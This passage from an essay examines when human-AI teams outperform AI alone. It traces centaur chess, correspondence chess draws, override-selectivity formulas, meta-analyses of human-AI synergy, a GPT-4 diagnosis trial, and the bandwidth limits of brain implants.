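The decline began before neural networks transformed chess engines. In 2017, Stockfish still evaluated positions using rules that its programmers had written and tuned. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced that December, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 Elo points, although the two programs ran on very different hardware. In 2019, Leela Chess Zero, another program that learned from self-play, beat a newer Stockfish 53.5–46.5, a lead of about 24 Elo points.

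Hal Terrie, an American chess master, cited both results in a US Chess Federation forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. He explained that a conventional engine tended to reject a sacrifice that paid off further ahead than it could search. The new programs could play such a sacrifice without calculating all its consequences, because they had learned from millions of practice games which kinds of moves tended to win in the end.

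One of the main ways ZackS and other early centaurs had contributed was by seeing beyond the engine's horizon, so neural networks improved engines where people had most to offer. These matches measured how much stronger engines had become, but no centaur took part, so they don't show how much a person could still add to an engine.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence games, which allow days for each move, give people the best chance of still contributing to chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines. Alex Relyea argued on the US Chess forum that an engine doesn't play much better after ten hours than after ten minutes, whereas a person can. In February 2016, a mailing-list contributor who signed as Tim cited an interview with the correspondence player Leonardo Ljubicic as evidence that humans still had something to add in these games.

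Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022, found that this was true until shortly before he won it. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives two examples from his earlier games. Against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, he rejected a castling move that a published opening guide and the engines of the time both favoured. Castling kept an extra pawn, but the opponent could block the position and draw. Edwards moved a rook to reach a different endgame, which was winning for reasons that lay far more moves ahead than the engines could calculate. In 2017 he beat Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move that appeared to lose a piece. A human had thought of the move before the game, and a computer had confirmed that it worked.

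The world championship final was much harder to win. Edwards took the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with a margin of 12. Edwards described his game against Sergey Osipov in the final as an attempt to use the ability humans still had to plan far ahead in a fixed pawn structure. His four-step plan required Osipov to advance one pawn to the third rank. After more than 40 moves of manoeuvring, the pawn had advanced only one square since he formed the plan. Edwards thought he could force it forward again, but not within 50 moves, after which a player may claim a draw if nobody has captured a piece or moved a pawn. He tried another plan and drew.

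Better tools had also reduced the value of human research. The 2014 centaurs gained most of their advantage in the opening. But by 2023, correspondence players could consult other engine users' analysis and a Chinese database that evaluated opening moves with a neural network. Tablebases gave the correct result for every endgame position with up to seven pieces. Edwards wrote that strong correspondence events now regularly ended without a single win.

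Participants in the US Chess discussion noticed the same thing. In the final that Edwards won, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. Relyea recalled another event with 54 draws and one decisive game. Another participant said the loser lost that game by giving away a piece in an equal position.

Correspondence results show that one expert with an engine can rarely beat another, even with days to think. They don't measure synergy, because no engine plays alone in these events. A weaker player who just copied the engine's moves might also draw nearly every game, but we can't tell from these results how often.

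### Why draws hide a small contribution

Draws limit how large a lead chess results can show. If a share d of games are drawn, a side that wins all the others scores 1 − d/2 per game, so the largest lead it can show is 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d) Elo points. This limit approaches zero as d approaches 1.

The table applies the formula to three events. The last column gives the number of games needed for one side's lead to reach twice the typical effect of chance, assuming that side wins two-thirds of the decisive games.

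| Event | Draws | Largest possible lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs against engines, 2014 | 61% | 141 Elo | About 90 |
| InfinityChess, 2017, first 12 rounds | 89% | 38 Elo | About 320 |
| Correspondence event recalled by Relyea | 98% | 6 Elo | About 2,000 |

In 2014, a tournament was just enough to show that one side was stronger if it won twice as many games as it lost. Showing the same advantage in top correspondence chess would take decades.

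High draw rates could therefore mean that people have stopped improving the engine's moves, or that they still improve them in ways that no longer change the result. If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, as most of the 2017 participants believed, no move can win unless the opponent makes a mistake. A person who found a slightly better way to draw would score no more for it.

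Neither explanation gives someone who only wants to win chess games a reason to include a human. The difference between them matters when we apply the lessons of chess to other work. A chess player can't do better than win, and a sound opponent will stop her from winning, but a scientist or an engineer usually has room to improve on the best result so far. A contribution too small to win a chess game might still be valuable in a field without this limit.

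Zipproth suggested making everyone play risky openings such as the King's Gambit, which would reduce the number of draws and make differences between players easier to see. But it would also take away the choice of opening, which was the centaurs' greatest strength in 2014.

### How long the centaur period lasted

Gwern Branwen, who criticised Cowen for generalising from freestyle chess, thought that centaurs had an advantage for "barely a decade" (Reddit comment, reposted in avturchin, 2018, *Gwern about centaurs*). He argued that the period would have been even shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on computer chess after Deep Blue, or if organisers had kept holding centaur tournaments. He considered it obvious that engines would keep improving until the human became a net liability.

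The estimate rises to 15 to 20 years if the period starts with Advanced Chess in 1998 and ends when the advantage became negligible. The 2014 tournament came 16 years after that start, and the 2017 event came 19 years after it. But the León matches never tested a centaur against an engine alone. Centaurs may well have been stronger than engines alone in 1998, when engines had more weaknesses, but the first open tests came in 2005.

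The tournament record supports an advantage for centaurs over engines from 2005 to 2014, although there is a gap in good evidence after 2008. The advantage was small by 2014 and had almost disappeared by 2017, which is closer to Branwen's estimate. Edwards's games suggest that it lasted a few years longer in correspondence chess. A careless centaur could be weaker than an engine, but the record doesn't establish Branwen's further claim that humans became a net liability. Even the sceptics of 2017 thought that a good centaur was at least as strong as an engine.

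In Go, Branwen thought any centaur period had lasted a year at most. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 but lost one game after badly misjudging a position. A top professional might have caught such errors. By May 2017, when a stronger version called Master beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, Branwen thought people were too far behind to help. He inferred this from how people played against the program, not from games between a human-AI team and the same program alone, so the evidence is much weaker than for chess.

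The shorter period in Go is still plausible because the program improved so quickly. Chess engines took about two decades to go from beating the world champion to making his advice nearly worthless. If people can usefully correct an AI only while the two are fairly close in ability, then the faster the AI improves, the shorter that period will be.

A commenter on avturchin's post, norswap, objected that games with limited options and no hidden information are a poor guide to everything people do. Branwen replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess when the results favoured teams. This is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer the objection, which applies equally to the centaurs' decline and their early victories.

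### Whether the human role moved

Some researchers think the human role in chess changed rather than simply shrank. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi's summary of the study, chess skill predicted results less well once strong engines were involved in the decisions, while skill at selecting, configuring and tuning engines became more important. This fits the success of amateurs such as Williams.

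The finding shows which people did best with engines, but not that a person choosing moves during the game improved on an engine an expert had configured beforehand. Someone also has to configure the engines in engine-only tournaments, so a person can be very important to the result without being a centaur.

Ciancarini and Pareschi propose a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between decisions where a human-AI team has synergy and those where it doesn't. The boundary moves as the AI improves. Once the AI is far ahead on a decision, a person has few chances to improve its choices and many to spoil them. If an engine finds the best move in 98 of 100 positions, for example, a person can correct at most two moves but could ruin the other 98. People might still be useful for setting the objective, choosing the tools, handling exceptions or supervising the whole process.

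They offer this as an interpretation of chess history and did not test it across the studies they mapped. Under this interpretation, a person who loses one job to the AI may find another at a higher level. But it gives no reason to expect her to keep the new job, and in chess people have already lost one such higher-level job.

In a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, Cowen recalled that the human in a centaur team usually contributed more by deciding which program to follow when several disagreed than by adding their own chess judgement. Engines later became so strong that this no longer helped. Programs that work on different principles, such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, then made it useful to choose between engines again, but by then a program could make the choice.

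Cowen quoted a report on a chess program that Tom Zahavy and his colleagues built at DeepMind. The program combined up to ten decision-making systems, starting with AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. When one approach failed, it switched to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone and was better at unusual puzzles by the mathematician Roger Penrose, which conventional chess programs often misjudge. The report didn't compare the program's choices with an expert human's, so it doesn't prove that a person would have chosen worse. But it shows that AI systems that make different mistakes can complement each other without a human.

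A person still decides which programs to buy, how much to spend on hardware and whether to enter the tournament. These decisions can affect the result more than any single move, but she can make them all before the game starts, without being joined to the engine.

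## 2019 to 2026: Experiments on when a person improves on AI alone

A good centaur chess player knew when to overrule the engine. Anyone who makes decisions with an AI's advice needs the same skill, whether diagnosing a patient or looking for fake hotel reviews. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured this skill in experiments that score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. How skilled the person needs to be depends mostly on how accurate the AI is.

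### How selective a person has to be

Suppose a task consists of yes/no questions. The AI answers correctly with probability a and the person with probability h. Their errors are independent, so the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest. When the two agree, she has nothing to decide. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, with these probabilities:

Only the person is right = h(1 − a)

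Only the AI is right = a(1 − h)

She sees the AI's answer and can override it with her own. Let g be the share of cases in which she overrides it when only she is right, and f the share in which she does so when only the AI is right. Every override either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so the team's accuracy is:

P(H+A) = a + g × h(1 − a) − f × a(1 − h)

If the AI is the more accurate of the two, synergy is positive when she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. This means g × h(1 − a) must exceed f × a(1 − h), or:

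g / f > [a / (1 − a)] / [h / (1 − h)]

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being correct divided by the person's odds. The left-hand side measures how selectively she overrides the AI, and it equals 1 if she overrides it as readily when it is correct as when it is wrong. In that case, if the AI is more accurate than she is, she will do worse than it would alone.

The table illustrates this with invented figures, for a person who is right 70 percent of the time and a set of 1,000 questions.

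| AI's accuracy | Questions only the person gets right | Questions only the AI gets right | g / f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 210 | 210 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 140 | 240 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 70 | 270 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 7 | 297 | 42 |

Suppose a person working with an AI on 1,000 cases overrides it in 60 percent of the cases where only she is right and 10 percent of those where only the AI is right. If the AI is 90 percent accurate, she corrects 42 mistakes and introduces 27, which raises the number of correct answers from 900 to 915. If the AI is 99 percent accurate and she overrides it at the same rates, she corrects about 4 mistakes and introduces about 30, so the number of correct answers falls from 990 to below 965, even though she is no worse at the task or at judging the AI.

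She would match the better AI if she overrode it in 84 percent of the cases where only she is right and in only 2 percent of the others. Even with perfect judgement, she would get only 7 more answers right per 1,000 than the AI alone.

In practice, people and AI systems often find the same questions hard. Let c be the covariance between their answers being right, which is the amount by which the probability that both are right exceeds a × h. The condition becomes:

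g / f > [a(1 − h) − c] / [h(1 − a) − c]

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the person 70 percent, a covariance of 0.03 (a correlation of about 0.2) raises the required ratio from 3.9 to 6, because she correctly answers only 40 of every 100 questions the AI misses, instead of 70. With a covariance of −0.03, she would correctly answer every question the AI missed and still need a ratio of 3.

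### When other models allow synergy

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, derived a condition that covers other kinds of prediction as well. They divide a task into types of case, on each of which the person and the algorithm have some average error. The team's error is a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the person can vary from one type of case to another. If the algorithm is better overall, synergy requires:

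(person's average error − algorithm's average error) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with the algorithm's relative weakness

Relative weakness is how far the algorithm's error on a type of case exceeds its average error, minus the same figure for the person. The left-hand side is the harm from relying on a weaker partner, and the right-hand side is the benefit of relying on her for the right types of case. For single yes/no questions, where the error is either 0 or 1, this reduces to the condition on g / f.

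The main example is a doctor who grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. She is off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm is off by 0.5. The patients are split evenly between two types.

| Doctor's error on each type | Algorithm's error on each type | Weight on the doctor | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.53 |
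| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the top row, the doctor trusts herself where she is weak, and the team does worse than either she or the algorithm does alone. In the middle row, she trusts herself in the right places, but she and the algorithm aren't different enough to make up for her larger average error. Synergy appears only in the bottom row, where the differences are larger. Even there, patients of the second type get a less accurate grade than the doctor would have given alone (an error of 0.46 instead of 0.35).

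Donahue and colleagues also proved that synergy is impossible if the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every type of case. The person can still contribute if the algorithm is better only on average. The proof assumes that the team's error on each type of case lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. It therefore doesn't cover teams that discuss a problem and reach an answer neither member would have reached alone, which is what some advocates of merging hope for.

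*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested how far apart a person and an AI can be in accuracy and still do better together than either does alone. In the experiment, 145 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks or one of each, taking account of each one's confidence.

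A person's answers and a network's answers correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A mixed pair therefore had more independent information and could beat a pair of networks even when each network was more accurate than the person. But this happened only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that if the person's and the network's errors were completely uncorrelated, the mixed pair could win with a larger gap in accuracy, though the gap would still have a limit.

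This study compared mixed pairs with pairs of networks, so it didn't measure synergy, meaning whether a mixed pair beats the AI alone. But two AIs may be the more relevant competitor for a merged human, since an employer who does without her could spend some of the savings on a second model. The result is encouraging for mixed pairs as long as the person keeps up and the available AIs tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

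The participants also had an easier job than someone working with an AI. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, and the statistical model chose the final answer. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 64 percent of the time when the model used only their answers, and 75 percent when it also used both members' confidence and corrected for their typical errors. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to large language models, using how predictable a text is to the model as a measure of its confidence. If methods like these work best, the person's useful role is to supply evidence to a program that makes the final choice.

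### Potential and achieved synergy in simulated chess teams

In *Modeling the Centaur* (2025), Shoresh and Loewenstein measured how much synergy was possible in a chess team and how much of it different ways of choosing moves could achieve. Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human players, stood in for the person and played at about 1900 Elo, the level of a strong club player. Its partner was a version of the self-taught engine Leela Chess Zero.

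Each partner suggested a move without searching ahead, and a "manager" chose between the suggestions when they differed. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one as White and one as Black from each of 500 openings. The table gives the results for partners of about equal strength.

| Who chose the moves | Score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with an expert engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
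| Team with a trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with an "oracle" as manager | 0.80 |

The expert was a newer version of Stockfish. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but the team scored no more than 0.50 with it. Shoresh and Loewenstein think its partners were too weak to make use of its choices. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, but Maia and Leela had to continue from the resulting position and often couldn't find the right follow-up moves.

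The trained manager received only the position, not the suggested moves, and learned from the results of past games which partner to rely on for each one. It improved on Maia alone by about 100 Elo points. Knowing the partners was therefore worth more than being much better than them at chess, which supports what the freestyle players said about their own skills. The manager did learn some chess, however, as it paid more attention to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones.

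The oracle simulated the outcome of each suggestion and chose the one with the better result. It could do this because it knew how both partners and the opponent would play, so no real manager could match it. Its score is an estimate of the team's potential.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger partners. With the weakest of the three, both the expert and the trained manager still produced synergy, and the expert did better. With the other two, only the oracle produced synergy. It seldom chose Maia's move, but those few choices were enough to improve on Leela alone.

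Achieved synergy fell short of potential synergy because managers had trouble identifying when the weaker partner was right. A manager loses a little each time it wrongly picks that partner, and it has very few good examples to learn from. Simple rules didn't help either. A manager that used a weighted sum of familiar features, such as piece count and king safety, chose the same partner every time.

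The same gap exists in the yes/no task. When the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the person 70 percent, perfect choices would add 70 correct answers per 1,000, while the fairly selective person described above added 15.

The oracle's score is weaker evidence that human ideas are valuable. All the teams paired Maia with Leela, so the experiment didn't test whether a second engine would have given the oracle as much to choose from. Some of the oracle's advantage also came from knowing the opponent's replies. No people took part in these games, though, and real centaurs could do more than pick one of two moves.

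### What experiments with people have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used very different measures, the analysis expressed the differences between these results in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 means the averages of two groups are half a standard deviation apart.

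Across 370 comparisons, people did much better with an AI than without one (augmentation averaged +0.64), but on average the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (synergy averaged −0.23). A 2023 review, *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explains that augmentation is so common because many studies gave people advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, so they could improve just by always following it.

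The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Experiments | Average synergy |
|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

The result for creative tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although its difference from the result for choices probably wasn't. The split by whether the person or the AI was better alone is much clearer. It counts against the missing premise in the argument for merging, because that premise concerns a future in which the AI is better, and teams lost the most in experiments where the AI was better alone.

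In one set of experiments in the analysis, people working with an AI beat the better of the two alone on one task and fell short of it on another. Participants saw the AI's prediction before making their own decision, and the AI was 73 percent accurate on both tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, a case of negative synergy, since they would have done better to accept every prediction. If people and the AI had made independent errors on the hotel reviews, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 88 percent.

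Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, which may also matter because the weaker member usually had the final say when the AI was better at the task.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because few of them used generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their earlier analysis for newer systems. They used AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to find relevant papers and extract their results. By 26 October 2026, the new analysis covered 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

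| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Augmentation | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Likely range for synergy | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The ranges overlap substantially, so we can't conclude that synergy has become worse. But there is no sign that generative AI has made it positive on average. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 unusual experiments from the 54 that measured synergy, the 2026 figure moved closer to zero, to −0.20, but was still clearly negative.

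The estimate comes from a small part of the research, since only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons (9 percent) included the AI working alone. Chess research has the same gap. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only 7 of their 84 groups of studies measured synergy, and none of these involved language models.

The automated method could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check 30 more. That model agreed with 90 percent of the decisions made from abstracts and 83 percent of those made from full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small, and two AI models may miss the same errors.

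Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the models people use today. If newer models are more accurate and people's own accuracy stays the same, the yes/no calculation suggests synergy will be harder to achieve on the same tasks.

### Doctors who had GPT-4 and did no better

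Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, reported a medical trial with all three baselines. They randomly assigned 50 doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine to work through written patient cases using their usual reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. Experts scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

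*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports median scores of 74 percent for people without GPT-4, 76 percent for people with it, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. By these medians, augmentation (the gain over people alone) was 2 percentage points and synergy (the gain over AI alone) was −16.

The trial was small. Its confidence interval for the benefit of giving doctors GPT-4 ran from −4 to +8 points, so they may have gained a modest amount or nothing. GPT-4's estimated advantage over doctors working without it was 16 points, but that estimate was even less precise, with an interval from 2 to 30. It also came from written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record, work that GPT-4 couldn't have done.

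Goh and colleagues proposed several reasons why the doctors benefited so little from a model that did so well alone. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their initial diagnoses or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial didn't test these explanations.

Dismissing an AI's good advice is called under-reliance, and people sometimes do it because they dislike or distrust automation. In the yes/no task, under-reliance means a high f, because the person replaces correct answers with wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's suggestion without looking for more information. It means a low g, because the person leaves mistakes that she could have corrected.

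Telling people to trust the AI either more or less is therefore not enough to create synergy. A person who trusts the AI more will accept more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct answers. If g and f fall by the same proportion, their ratio doesn't change, and her score moves closer to the AI's without rising above it.

The more accurate the AI is, the more unequal the two errors become. The person in the table would lose at most 7 correct answers in 1,000 by accepting every answer from a 99 percent accurate AI, but 290 by always insisting on her own.

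### Whether better teamwork would recover the loss

People who are more optimistic about human-AI teams reply that the experiments tested poor ways of working together. Vaccaro and her colleagues interpret their own results this way. They think synergy requires people to be better at some parts of a task, the AI to be better at others, and a good way of assigning the parts. In most experiments, the person and the AI both answered the whole question, and the person then chose between the answers.

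The 2024 analysis contained only three experiments in which researchers assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Average synergy was +0.22, but the likely range ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so this is very weak evidence. The 2026 analysis found that teams with some division of labour had significantly higher synergy than those without, though higher synergy can still be negative. The researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

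Dividing tasks well is the most promising part of the reply because it avoids having to choose between two answers. If the person does only what she is better at, she has few opportunities to spoil the AI's work. But this requires some part of the work that she does better, and when an AI catches up on that part too, the best division leaves her with nothing to do.

There is less evidence that better interfaces help. In the 2024 analysis, neither showing people how confident the AI was nor explaining its answer made a significant difference to synergy. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with higher augmentation. They may have helped people notice the AI's mistakes, or persuaded them to follow the AI more often when it was more accurate than they were.

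In response to the disappointing medical result, *From Tool to Teammate* ran a randomised trial of a custom version of GPT-4 with instructions for collaborating with clinicians on a diagnosis. It started from the premise that doctors had lacked the skill and experience to prompt the model well. If this is right, some of the 16-point loss came from how doctors used the tool and could disappear with practice or a better design, though recovering all of it would only bring synergy up to zero.

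Training could also make the person better at the task. Raising her accuracy from 70 to 95 percent would lower the ratio she needs with a 99 percent accurate AI from 42 to about 5. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which four elite grandmasters improved after studying chess concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a superhuman program. But a person who learns from the AI may also come to make the same mistakes, and so have less to add.

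A person might also be worth including even if she lowers the average score. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology, a few errors do far more damage than the rest, and people may be able to catch some of them. In the yes/no calculation, if correcting one of the AI's mistakes does ten times as much good as spoiling one of its correct answers does harm, the ratio she needs with a 99 percent accurate AI falls from 42 to about 4. This works only if she would recognise the AI's worst errors, and a second AI looking for the same errors might recognise them too.

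The best evidence of people improving on a stronger AI comes from research on transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, report that an algorithm predicted the patients' risk of returning to hospital much better than the best human expert. A model that combined the algorithm with the experts' intuition did better still. Saghafian took part in this research, and he and Idan use it to argue that AI development in many fields should focus on such combinations.

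Saghafian and Idan call the combined model a centaur and compare it to a merger between two companies, as opposed to a partnership. The merger takes place while the model is learning, when it absorbs patterns from people's judgements but limits how far those judgements can influence it. They credit much of the success of large language models to training with human feedback, which they think moved the models towards being centaurs. By this definition, an AI that works entirely alone could count as a centaur. The transplant result shows that experts knew something the algorithm had missed and that a model could learn it from them, after which it may no longer need their input.

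## 2024 to 2026: What brain implants can change

In most experiments on human-AI teams, people read the AI's answer on a screen and responded with a keyboard or mouse. Advocates of merging can fairly object that none of these people had a brain implant. Whether an implant would help depends on what limits a team without one. Information might reach the person too slowly, her commands might reach the AI too slowly, she might think too slowly, or her judgement might be worse than the AI's.

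The doctors who gained almost nothing from GPT-4 could easily read its suggestions. Connecting it directly to their brains would have saved them some typing, but they would still have had to decide which suggestions to believe. So far, brain implant companies have mostly worked on getting commands out of the brain.

### What implants do for patients

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant on 28 January 2024. According to Vance, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and software uses it to move a cursor. Before the operation, Arbaugh tapped a screen with a stick in his mouth.

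Neuralink's brain implant is still experimental. The company had 21 participants by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's publications. By November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* noted that Neuralink had not said how many people would take part or when the trial would end.

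Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Clicking the one lit square in a grid of 900 conveys log₂(900), or about 9.8 bits, so 10 bits per second is roughly one correct click per second. By Neuralink's figures, people without paralysis average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several participants using the implant have reached this range, and one, Nick, exceeded 10 in his first week.

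These results are excellent for people who can't use a mouse, but the implant offers everyone else about the speed they already have. The test also measures only how quickly someone can point, because the program sets the targets.

Devices that stay outside the skull are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband that picks up electrical signals from the forehead and measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse. The mouse figures are lower than Neuralink's because the tests differ, so rates are only comparable within the same test.

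Implants can also decode speech. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The system decoded her attempts to speak at 62 words per minute, getting about 24 percent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 9 percent with a vocabulary of 50. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reports an error rate of only 2.5 percent with the larger vocabulary. The participant, a man with ALS, used the system for conversation at about 32 words per minute.

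Neuralink's participants have typed at up to 40 words per minute by linking letters to imagined finger movements. An advanced typist manages about 120, and a presenter speaks at about 160.

Getting information into the brain is harder. Neuralink's vision trial has not started, although the company has put a visual implant in a blind cat. Scientists have worked on retinal implants for decades, but in 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister wrote that every recipient was still legally blind. Holz and colleagues (2025) had better results with PRIMA, a newer retinal chip. After a year, 26 of the 32 patients they assessed could read noticeably more of an eye chart. That is a major improvement for someone with failing sight, but still far below healthy vision.

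### What companies plan for healthy users

Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active studies for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment, and none for healthy volunteers. The company plans to start putting implants in healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

Merge Labs wants to avoid putting hardware in brain tissue. Its device would connect to neurons through molecules and send information by ultrasound. UNIAN reported that a commercial product could take years or decades. Altman has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head, but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it.

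MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) names the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman among the founders of Merge Labs. They aim for much higher bandwidth than existing devices offer, with an AI system that would interpret noisy signals and adapt to each user. The company launched without performance figures to support these research goals.

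Other companies are trying to avoid surgery. Constantin (2026) reported in *The pieces are finally in place* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound, using chips licensed from the medical-imaging company Butterfly Network. Conduit is training AI models to turn recordings from outside the skull into text.

Bashkansky (2026), a researcher at Conduit, describes how a healthy person might use such a device at work. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, she imagines putting on a headband one morning in 2027 and reviewing the work of an AI agent that has been running for more than a day. A plot confuses her, and Conduit's model turns her vague thought into a request to relabel it. The model automatically sends the request to the agent, which starts working on it.

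This prediction comes from someone with a stake in the company, but it's useful because it is so optimistic. The headband removes the typing, but she still spends ten seconds looking at each plot, paragraph or equation while the agent waits for her to react. Conduit's model also supplies most of the wording by predicting what she wants.

### Musk's bandwidth claim and the ten-bit estimate

Musk's case for more bandwidth assumes that the brain produces useful thoughts much faster than the fingers can express them.

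Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. They calculate this from the number of different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist presses a key.

An advanced typist produces two words per second, or about ten characters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂(27), or about 4.8 bits. But English is predictable, and a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, so the typist's rate is:

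2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters. Meister restated the result in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

Slow fingers might explain the typing result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-breaking solver took 5.5 seconds to study a cube that could have been in any of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements. He therefore took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second, without having to turn the cube quickly.

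| Task | Information and time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing at 120 words per minute | 10 bits each second | 10 |
| Speaking at 160 words per minute | About 13 bits each second | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Most of these figures come from champions or experts. The average typist in a Finnish study of 168,000 people typed 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second.

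The senses take in far more than this. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives. Zheng and Meister can't explain why it keeps so little, but they suspect it is partly because people can pursue only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one by one.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that our thoughts are much richer than what we can express. A person could think or do any of about 1,000 things at a given moment, which makes it feel as if she could do them all at once. The paper predicts that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggests that he use a telephone instead.

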